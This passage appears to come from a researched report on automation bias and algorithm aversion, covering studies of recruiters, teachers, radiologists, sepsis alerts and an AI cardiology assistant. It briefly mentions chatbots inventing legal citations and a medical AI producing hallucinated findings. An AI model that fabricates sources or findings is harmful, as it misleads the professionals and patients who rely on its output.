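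Patients and job applicants may think the same about themselves. Jackson Lu, who worked with Qin on the meta-analysis, told MIT that people want a recruiter or doctor who can see them as distinct from others, and feel that AI cannot grasp their personal situations. In *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from the Spanish business school Esade, Ana Valenzuela, one of Zehnle's co-authors, predicts that people will respond more positively to any AI that signals it can recognise their uniqueness. Her team's figures only weakly support this. The average aversion was −0.13 with such a signal and −0.24 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

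Fear of replacement is a plausible motive, but these experiments do not isolate it. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to bet on the model against another participant than against themselves, and suggested that aversion may be stronger among people whose forecasts the algorithm might replace. But Logg's airline experiment found the same pattern among people who had no job forecasting passenger numbers, with 88% choosing the algorithm over another person's forecast and 66% choosing it over their own. Overconfidence in their own judgment would be enough to explain the difference.

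Qin and colleagues report that people favour AI more in countries with low unemployment, and Lu's explanation is that people who worry about AI replacing them are less likely to embrace it. But these countries differ from others in many other ways. Aversion to AI was also stronger where more people had degrees and used the internet, which we would not expect from fear of unemployment alone. A better test would compare workers using the same system, some with a promise from their employer to keep them on and some without.

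A worker may also refuse automated help because they expect **blame for the outcome**. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research by Shaffer and others (2013), who found that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a human. A doctor who expects this reaction has a reason to ignore a diagnostic program even if it is usually right. The doctor might make a slightly worse decision by consulting a colleague instead, but have a better defence if it goes wrong.

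Blame can also push people towards a system. The Canadian judges and lawyers mentioned earlier preferred to use risk tools they doubted, because the tools lowered their own professional risk. The effect depends on which error workers expect to be blamed for. If a bank investigates every bad loan that an officer approved against the system's advice, but never investigates when the system turns away a good customer, the officer will learn to comply. An officer whose colleagues mock anyone who lets the computer decide will learn to override it.

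People may refuse a system simply because it creates extra work. Li and colleagues describe the Technology Acceptance Model, a long-established theory that people accept a tool according to how useful and how easy to use it seems. Suppose a program takes a nurse one minute per patient and improves the decision for one patient in 200. Each improvement then takes more than three hours of the nurse's time. The hospital might consider that worthwhile, but the nurse notices the extra minutes every day and an improvement perhaps once a fortnight. Alert fatigue, in which clinicians stop paying attention to frequent warnings, is a familiar result.

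Like the operator in Lee and See's example, the nurse may trust the system completely and still not use it. Better evidence of its accuracy won't change what such people do, but making the system quicker to use might.

### When refusal is reasonable

Much of what researchers call algorithm aversion may be reasonable. Strictly, the term means preferring a human even when the algorithm does at least as well. Only 137 of the 440 results in Zehnle's data, or 31%, come from experiments that described the AI as equal or superior to the human. The AI was inferior in another 28, and its relative performance was not classified in the remaining 275. Most of the experiments also compared AI with a human expert, and someone who prefers a doctor to an AI of unknown quality may be choosing sensibly.

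People take quality into account when they know about it. Average aversion to AI was −0.53 when the experimenters described it as inferior, −0.23 when they described it as equal in quality, and −0.11 when they described it as superior. The last figure was not reliably different from zero. Workers are right to refuse a poor system, and they may discover that it is poor before managers do, for example when its training data came from another region or an earlier year.

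Workers can also have good reason to override an excellent system when they have information it lacks. A shop manager may know that roadworks will close the street on Thursday, and a doctor can see that a patient is struggling to stand. This could not happen in Dietvorst's studies, where the person and the model had the same facts.

A standard result from the mathematics of combining forecasts shows when such knowledge is worth using. Suppose that the manager's forecasts and the system's are both right on average. The most accurate mixture of the two gives the manager's forecast some weight only if

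correlation between their errors < system's typical error ÷ manager's typical error

The correlation is near 1 if the system and the manager tend to miss in the same direction on the same days, and 0 if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the system typically misses by 20 units and the manager by 40, a ratio of 0.5. If both work from the same sales history, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. The manager's forecast then adds nothing, and the manager should order what the system recommends.

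If the manager also hears about local events, the correlation might fall to 0.2. The manager's forecast should now get some weight, but only about 14%, which reduces the typical miss from 20 units to 19. A person who is much less accurate than the system should therefore usually adjust its forecast slightly rather than replace it, even when they have knowledge of their own.

However, averages over all days understate the value of what the manager knows about Thursday. With the street closed, the system might miss by 100 units and the manager by 40, so the manager's forecast should count for more that day. But a manager with only a hunch about Thursday may feel just as sure. Records of managers' overrides can help distinguish knowledge from hunches, because overrides based on knowledge the system lacks should be more accurate than the recommendations they replaced.

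Dietvorst's participants rejected the model for all ten students before seeing any of them. They also knew they would receive no facts that the model lacked, so extra information about a student could not justify their choice.

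## Why do people let a machine's errors through?

People miss many of a machine's errors because they don't look for them. Checking takes time and rarely finds an error when the system is usually right. But people also accept errors that are in plain view. They may overestimate the machine's competence, start from its answer instead of the evidence, or feel that the decision is no longer entirely theirs.

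### Rare errors are easy to miss

People tend to miss rare things even when finding them is their only task. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. When only one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, although they knew the proportion in advance. Majority votes among seven students appeared to miss even more, because most students made the same mistake.

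Like these students, who had no machine to check, a reviewer whose program is right 94% of the time is looking for something rare. A run of correct outputs can make checking seem pointless. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another became careful again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

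That renewed care may not last. The same researchers had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced defects. Participants resolved 12 of 24 defects after seeing the agent fail visibly, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. The numbers are small, but a single success may be enough to make people relax.

### Do better systems make people careless?

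If success makes people relax, a better system could lead to worse decisions. Dell'Acqua's 2022 working paper, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models how this might happen. A recruiter can either accept an AI's answer or make an effort and find the right answer for certain. Suppose the recruiter thinks the effort is worthwhile only if it raises their chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. If the AI leaves them 80% sure about a candidate, they make the effort and always decide correctly. If a better AI leaves them 92% sure, they accept its answer and are right 92% of the time. The recruiter chooses sensibly in both cases but makes more mistakes with the better AI.

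Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each judged from 44 CVs whether applicants were good enough at mathematics for a software job. The CVs came from data on people who had taken an international skills test, so Dell'Acqua could check every decision against a test score. Recruiters knew how accurate their AI was and earned a bonus for their own accuracy. After 12 practice CVs, their results were roughly as follows:

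| AI's accuracy | Seconds per CV | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 19 | 74% |
| Over 99% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters clearly spent longer on each CV with the weaker AI than with the 85% AI. But those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI, which suggests that the weaker AI made people work harder rather than that the better one made them lazy.

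The evidence about accuracy is much weaker. The one-point difference between the 75% and 85% groups could easily be due to chance. Dell'Acqua also used a score that took recruiters' confidence into account. The group with the weaker AI did better on this score, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the HBS AI Institute's 2026 look back at the study, overstates the results by calling them "clear and striking".

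Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that recruiters whose AI was 85% accurate would have done far better by accepting everything it recommended. On balance, under-reliance hurt their results more than over-reliance did. The recruiters were right only 72% of the time on their own, which conflicts with the model's assumption that people can find the right answer by trying harder. Collins also notes that the instructions praised the better AI more warmly, so we can't tell from the experiment whether recruiters responded to the accuracy figure or to the praise.

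Other research on automated diagnosis fits this reading. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but their dependence grows less than the improvement warrants.

### When teachers left a harsh mark in place

People also accept errors that are easy to see, which rarity and effort can't explain. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, gave 1,339 working teachers in Greece a student's answer marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five parts were correct. For some teachers, four parts were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the mark to a colleague or an AI grading system. They asked each teacher for their own mark and measured how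 far it was from the fair one.

When the mark was harsh, the remaining gap averaged 1.39 points under the colleague label and 1.59 under the AI label, a difference of 0.20 points, or 14%. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was lenient, the gap was about 1.9 points under the colleague label and 1.8 under the AI label, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

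The label explains only a small part of the unfairness that remained. A teacher who changed nothing would have left a gap of three points, and the average gap was nearly half that even when a harsh mark came from a colleague. Teachers left larger gaps with lenient marks than with harsh ones, whichever label they saw.

The AI label had the clearest effect on teachers who were under 51 (0.46 points), held a postgraduate degree (0.44), taught humanities (0.53) or rated their own technological literacy highly (0.49). The effect was small and not reliably different from zero among older teachers, those with only a first degree, science and mathematics teachers, and those less confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the uncertainty ranges overlap.

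Megalokonomou's explanation, in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, is that people read strictness as competence. After marking, teachers rated the original grader on qualities such as ability and responsibility. The researchers linked 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility. These shares overlap, so they add up to more than 100%.

The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the effect. Teachers may have adjusted their ratings to justify the marks they had just given. The average ratings also count against it, because teachers considered the AI less able than a colleague even when its mark was harsh. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant".

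The list of correct answers made this task easier than ordinary marking, where teachers have to judge the work themselves and may be tired or short of time. Goulas and colleagues think these conditions could make teachers rely on an AI either more or less.

### When the machine answers first

Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one sees, may explain why teachers left so much of the error in place under both labels. Goulas and colleagues conclude that teachers anchored strongly on the suggested mark. However, every teacher saw a suggested mark of 5, so the experiment cannot show how far from the fair mark they would have graded without a suggestion.

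A machine's answer can also affect what evidence a person then collects. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked doctors to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered. The classification was worthless because the drug was equally effective in both groups.

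In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without the drug. The doctors then rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
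|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works: share treated** | 89% | 56% | |
| **Drug works: doctors' rating** | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| **Drug useless: share treated** | 78% | 37% | |
| **Drug useless: doctors' rating** | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The doctors missed some of the evidence because of their choices. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated on average. They could see that most treated patients recovered, but had little chance to learn how many would have recovered without treatment. This explanation is weaker for the second experiment, where doctors left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated. Most of those patients recovered, but doctors still rated the useless drug at 47.

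The experiments don't show that doctors defer to AI in particular, because no group saw a classification from a human. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public, in a study that did not attribute the classification to an AI. In the first experiment, doctors' opinions of the AI's reliability also did not predict how they used the drug.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the doctors may have behaved sensibly. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have strong reason not to, and these doctors knew nothing else about the disease. This is a good defence of their first few prescriptions, but it is less convincing as a defence of what they believed after 60 patients.

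*Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses a person who receives AI advice and then decides how much more information to gather, at a cost. The advice can lead even someone who reasons perfectly to gather so much less that their final decision is worse than it would have been without the advice.

### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they look at it and follow the machine anyway. They base this distinction on two older explanations of these errors. One is that people save mental effort by not searching. The other is that they trust the machine too much, so even evidence they have seen does not change their minds.

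For the weak form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite an experiment by Lyell and others (2017), in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In simple cases, incorrect advice raised omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8%, compared with working without advice. Students made commission errors partly because they looked at less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice.

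In a 2025 experiment by Rosbach and others, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI help, the experts adopted an AI recommendation that contradicted their own assessment. The switch made 29 estimates better and 38 worse. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 harmful switches as automation bias. But the experts could not know beforehand which switches would help, so counting only the harmful ones as bias judges the experts by their luck. The split of 38 harmful to 29 helpful switches could also easily be due to chance. A fairer test would be whether the experts deferred more often than the AI's record justified, or in cases where they had reason to doubt it.

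It is hard to say which form affected Vinas's doctors. Every recovery appeared on their screens, so they did not miss the evidence the way Lyell's students did. They may never have compared the recovery rates, or they may have noticed that the rates were similar and trusted the classification anyway.

Jovchevski and colleagues consider the negligence in the weak form a serious failing when lives are at stake. They regard the strong form as giving up one's judgment, but accept that deferring can be rational when a system is much better than people at something they cannot check, or cannot check in a reasonable time.

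### When is it reasonable not to check?

Suppose that a program makes an error in 1% of cases, a check has a 50% chance of catching it, and each missed error costs $1,000. A check then saves

0.01 × 0.5 × $1,000 = $5

on average. If the reviewer's time costs $40 an hour, a check that takes more than seven and a half minutes loses money. Someone who skips it will let errors through, but may be making the best use of their time.

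The 50% catch rate may be too high, since people are bad at spotting rare things. If the reviewer catches only 20% of errors, each check is worth $2. The 1% error rate is an average, and the rate may vary widely between cases. If 100 unusual claims out of every 1,000 contain nine of the ten errors, then at a 50% catch rate a check is worth $45 on each unusual claim and about 56 cents on each of the others. A reviewer who can recognise the unusual claims should check only those.

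Checks also vary in how much work they take. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) distinguishes early checks, which catch obvious errors, from deeper ones that require redoing the work or consulting an expert. An expected saving of $5 may justify a quick look but not an audit. This reasoning doesn't excuse a lawyer who files a chatbot's invented citations, because looking up a case takes only minutes.

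Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a check should last. Suppose that an error takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to fix, but 600 minutes to put right if nobody finds it in time. Another minute of checking pays only while the chance that the work still contains an undiscovered error is above

5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%

A sensible worker checks the system's output only if its error rate is above 0.85%, and stops once the chance of a remaining error falls to that level. Improving the system from 20% errors to 2% would therefore save time but leave just as many errors in the finished work.

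The calculation depends on knowing the error rate. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks a system's error rate is a tenth of what it is saves about 12 minutes per task but ends up 33.5 minutes worse off because of the extra errors. This case assumes that the system errs more than 8.5% of the time. A worker who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only seven minutes. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85%, someone would have to check 352 outputs and find no errors. The model describes what a rational worker would do, and Lijo tested its predictions on AI reviewers rather than people, so actual workers may behave differently.

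### Whose loss counts?

The reviewer may not bear the $1,000 loss in the first calculation. If the employer pays for mistakes and judges reviewers by how many claims they process, checking takes the reviewer's time and gains them nothing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that shallow review becomes rational even for careful people when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. It cites experiments in which people engaged more with checking when it took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious.

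A reviewer may also feel less responsible because the machine appears to share the decision. The teacher experiment offers some support for this, since its analysis linked acceptance of harsh marks to a belief that the AI was accountable for them. However, an AI grader cannot be held accountable as a teacher can, because it cannot face consequences or make amends to a student.

People sometimes let a machine's error through because overriding it carries a personal risk. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on NarxCare, an American system that scores patients' risk of misusing prescription drugs. Doctors who depart from its recommendations may be flagged as "overprescribers", which can damage their reputations and even lead to the loss of their licences. Jovchevski and colleagues do not call this automation bias, because a doctor who sees the error and still complies is responding to the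 threat of punishment.

The employer's calculation can also leave out harm to other people. Suppose an insurance program wrongly rejects a valid $1,000 claim for a damaged roof. The customer can't afford the repair and suffers $10,000 of damage when it rains. With the same 1% error rate and 50% chance of detection, a check is worth $50 to the customer. But the insurer saves $1,000 by missing the error, so it has no financial reason to pay for the check unless the customer complains or a regulator intervenes.

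## How do doctors and nurses use automated advice?

Doctors give too little weight to programs that are usually right, and they also follow some suggestions that are wrong. On hospital wards, doctors and nurses dismiss most of the alerts they receive, often for good reasons. Even so, clinicians in several trials found more disease or made fewer mistakes with AI than without it.

### Radiologists with an accurate program

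Agarwal and colleagues used their model of how people combine evidence to study 227 radiologists, doctors who diagnose disease from medical images. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They judged old chest X-rays with no other information, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The AI, trained on 224,316 X-rays, gave the probability of each disease but did not use clinical histories. The researchers scored the radiologists against the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

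The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, so most of them would have done better by copying it. When they saw its predictions, the gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy did not reliably improve. By contrast, seeing clinical histories reduced their average error by 4%.

Only 16% of the radiologists surveyed thought the AI was inaccurate, so open distrust doesn't explain this. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference either. The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. Predictions helped when the AI gave a disease a very low probability, or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when the AI gave a middling probability, or when the radiologist was already confident that the disease was absent.

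Agarwal and colleagues trace these results to two mistakes. The first is automation neglect, which means giving the AI's evidence too little weight. On a scale where 1 is the ideal weight, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence 0.26 and their own 0.87. The second is counting the same evidence twice, which does the most harm when the AI is uncertain.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a lung condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow on an image and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI, working from the same image, gives 30%. The radiologist has already taken the shadow into account, so the AI's lower figure is a reason to come down from 50%, even though it is three times the usual rate and would alarm someone who knew nothing about the patient. In the experiment, AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' estimates on average, when they should have lowered them.

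Telling radiologists to trust the AI more would help them benefit more from its confident predictions, but might lead them to make larger errors with its uncertain ones.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give most cases either to the AI or to a radiologist who can't see its prediction. When the AI was confident that a disease was absent, it did better alone than radiologists who could see its answer. Radiologists did better without the AI when it was uncertain. They also took about 4% longer when they used it.

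The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis does. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the researchers calculate that the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take about half the cases and judge most of those without the AI. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly would work with the AI far more often, so better training could change the best division.

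Agarwal and colleagues caution that their conclusion may not hold for generative AI, which can explain its advice and answer questions. But doctors have also made poor use of a chatbot. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and medical reasoning, describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access left most of GPT-4's advantage unused, though the scores don't show whether they rejected its right answers or never asked for them.

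### Doctors who followed wrong suggestions

The best-known evidence of over-reliance in radiology is an experiment from 2023. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. Each mammogram came with a grade that the radiologists were told an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

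| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a statement from RSNA, which published the research, Dratsch expected wrong AI suggestions to sway less experienced radiologists but was surprised that they also swayed experts. Nobody graded the mammograms without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the errors the radiologists would have made anyway.

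*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* makes a fairer comparison, because the same nine readers judged the same brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a dangerous bulge in an artery), inexperienced readers called the scan normal in 23% of readings, compared with 63% without the AI. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% both times. Each percentage is based on just 30 readings, but experience seems to have protected these readers from the AI's errors better than it protected the readers in Dratsch's study.

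Neither experiment shows how AI affects ordinary screening, where wrong suggestions may be much rarer. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and reduced the reading workload by 44%. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, a figure that should have been lower with AI if readers had often accepted its false alarms. AI has also helped doctors find growths during colonoscopies, although one study found that after using it routinely, doctors detected fewer growths without it than before.

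Doctors also follow wrong advice from chatbots, even after training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what chatbots can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or conventional resources as they wished. Half the doctors received the unaltered recommendations, while for the other half the researchers planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

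Doctors with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9% on a score that covered their diagnoses, their reasoning and the tests they proposed. Doctors whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the six cases averaged 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with good recommendations, it averaged about 62% on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the bad advice was probably larger.

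The trial shows that trained doctors remain vulnerable to bad recommendations, but it can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it is unclear whether doctors given three good recommendations and three bad ones did worse than they would have alone.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) compared doctors' diagnoses with and without AI suggestions. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant followed each conversation and suggested diagnoses, but doctors could see its suggestions in only some of the consultations. They could then submit up to three diagnoses, which included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with visible suggestions and 62.3%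 of those without.

When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, doctors who could see it put the same wrong diagnosis first 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for doctors who could not see it. Doctors made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion because the cases were hard and the same symptoms pointed both them and the assistant to the wrong diagnosis. The difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. The overall benefit of the assistant is clearer, but it may be smaller in real clinics because the study used difficult cases and doctors could not look anything up. The researchers' affiliations also include the company that makes the assistant.

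### Why staff ignore alerts

A doctor can choose when to consult a chatbot, but alerts interrupt whatever the doctor or nurse is doing. False alarms accumulate quickly in warnings about sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, offers hospitals a program that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a test of the program's first version on 38,455 hospital stays, in which it caught only 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its positive results were correct.

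Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the program flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

The improvement is less impressive to staff who have to answer the alerts, because the program can flag the same patient many times. Wong and colleagues also counted each high score separately and found that staff would have had to check between 24 and 69 of them to find one that came within four hours of the onset of sepsis.

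Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals in the Boston area. There were six false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, but 24 when they counted predictions. They also simulated a common remedy, muting a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first. With muting, the program did little better than chance at identifying which patients were about to develop sepsis, probably because early false alarms silenced later, correct ones.

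Whether it is reasonable to ignore such alerts depends partly on how long the checks take and how many lives they save. If a check takes five minutes and one alert in 25 is true, a nurse spends about two hours on checks for each true alert. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* cites a study of a different sepsis program at five hospitals, in which mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed an alert within three hours. If prompt checking caused all of that difference, it would save about one life for every 30 true alerts, which would take about 63 hours of checking.

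On those figures, a hospital should want its nurses to check every alert. But the benefit may be much smaller, because clinicians chose which alerts to answer promptly and may have recognised some of the sepsis without the alert. The calculation also omits the risk of leaving one sick patient to check on another.

The case for ignoring alerts is stronger with prescriptions. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which clinicians overrode a median of 87% of drug interaction warnings. It also describes a medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. Reviewers later judged 92% of these clinically insignificant, which leaves about four per admission that mattered.

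An alert can be factually correct and still not worth acting on. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, pharmacists judged the content of most warnings appropriate but considered many of them irrelevant to the patient. For example, a doctor may already know that two drugs interact and have arranged blood tests to watch for problems. Overriding an alert in such a case is not under-reliance, so an override rate of 87% overstates how often doctors rely too little on alerts.

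Some overrides clearly depend on what the doctor knows. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* examined 2,361 warnings that a patient's genes might affect how the body processes a painkiller. Doctors overrode 60% of these warnings when the patient had taken a painkiller of this type before, but only 4% when the patient had not. Rheumatologists, who treat joint disease, overrode 57%, compared with 4% for doctors in emergency care. These doctors were evidently not dismissing every warning by reflex, although a patient's past use doesn't prove that the drug is safe.

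Some doctors dismiss warnings by reflex. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia. Some recognised familiar alerts by their title or colour and felt they dealt with them quickly and well. Others clicked through alerts automatically, and one compared the work to "whack-a-mole". Making a mistake could prompt a doctor to start reading alerts again, but the habit of clicking through them tended to return when nothing else went wrong.

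*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that this habit can make clinicians miss true alerts. Giving alerts different levels of urgency may help. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a hospital's system stopped 97% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54% of those that triggered a warning and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. But the levels also depended on the type of problem, so doctors may have responded to its seriousness as well as to the label.

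### When hospital rules decide

Nurses often have less freedom than doctors to ignore an alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes the experience of Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada. When a sepsis alert appeared for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure, the nurse in charge told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, so her kidneys might not cope and the fluid could enter her lungs. He refused, even after the nurse in charge repeated the instruction. A doctor who overheard them ordered a drug that raised the woman's blood pressure without adding fluid.

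By Hart's account, this was a commission error in the making. The evidence against the standard treatment was visible on the patient's body, but the protocol required staff to act on the prediction. The hospital declined to comment on the case, but said that AI supports rather than replaces its staff's judgment.

Hospital rules can also force staff to spend time on alerts they don't believe. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse in California, estimated that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy still required bedside staff to assess each one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Mitchell's employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that it tests and monitors its systems rigorously. Counting only whether staff respond would overstate their trust in the alerts, because they were required to respond.

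Staff may also rarely use a program for reasons other than distrust. Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands introduced a program that predicted which emergency patients would need a hospital bed. Four months later, about half of the 25 staff who answered a survey said they rarely used it. The predictions were still accurate, but staff had to open a separate screen to see them, and a high predicted probability of admission did not reserve a bed. Nurses had no authority to admit patients, and doctors often waited for test results or a specialist's agreement.

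### Why supervision worked better in cardiology

A trial in cardiology had a more encouraging result. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave nine general cardiologists the past records of 107 real patients, most with suspected inherited heart disease. Two cardiologists assessed each patient, one with help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. The cardiologist with AMIE could read its assessment and question it. Specialists in inherited heart disease then compared the two cardiologists' assessments without knowing which was made with AMIE.

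The specialists found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assessments made with AMIE and 24.3% of those made without it. Important content was missing from 17.8% of the assisted assessments and 37.4% of the unassisted ones. Overall, the specialists preferred the assisted assessment for 46.7% of patients and the unassisted one for 32.7%, and rated the rest a tie.

The cardiologists reported that AMIE produced a clinically significant hallucination, a statement with no basis in the patient's records, in 6.5% of cases. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that cardiologists usually identify such errors when they supervise the system. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that AMIE helped, because the 6.5% includes only the hallucinations the cardiologists noticed. The specialists still found significant errors in 14 assisted assessments, and the published results don't show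 how many of those errors originated with AMIE.

The cardiology and Pakistani trials got different results partly because they were designed to measure different things. In Pakistan, researchers planted errors in half of one group's recommendations to see how much harm bad advice would do. The cardiology trial left AMIE's advice unchanged and measured its overall effect, including all the cases where it was right, so the two results are compatible.

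The cardiologists were also in a better position to check the advice than Agarwal's radiologists, who worked from the same X-rays as their AI. AMIE had only written test reports, while the cardiologists could examine the original scans as well. In one case, two tests gave different figures for how well a patient's heart was pumping. AMIE did not have the test dates and treated the difference as an error. The cardiologists checked the patient's chart and found that both figures were right, because the patient had received treatment between the tests.

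They could also ask AMIE to explain its answers, which is impossible with a bare probability. When it described an abnormality that was not in a scan report, a cardiologist questioned it and it retracted the claim. Being able to question it is useful but doesn't prove that it is reliable, since a chatbot that retracts claims easily might also retract a correct one.

The kind of help mattered too. AMIE's largest measured benefit was fewer omissions, and the specialists' comments suggest that wrong or missing diagnoses were about as common with it as without it. A cardiologist can judge a suggestion to order a forgotten test without working out how far to move an estimate from 50% towards 30%. But a long list of suggestions could lead to tests the patient doesn't need, and the specialists criticised some assisted assessments for excessive detail and overreach.

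These trials differ in too many ways to show which feature made the cardiologists' supervision more successful. Planting a few known errors in AMIE's assessments would at least show how many the cardiologists catch.

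## How do judges, lawyers and public officials use automated advice?

Judges often override the scores that courts give them about defendants, and in one large American city most judges would have done better to override less. Lawyers have trusted automated advice too much, filing briefs that cite cases a chatbot invented. The evidence about public officials is thinner, but staff at one child-welfare hotline were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.

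### How a pretrial risk score works

After an arrest in the United States, a judge usually decides whether the defendant can go home until the case ends. A pretrial risk score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or commit a new crime if released.

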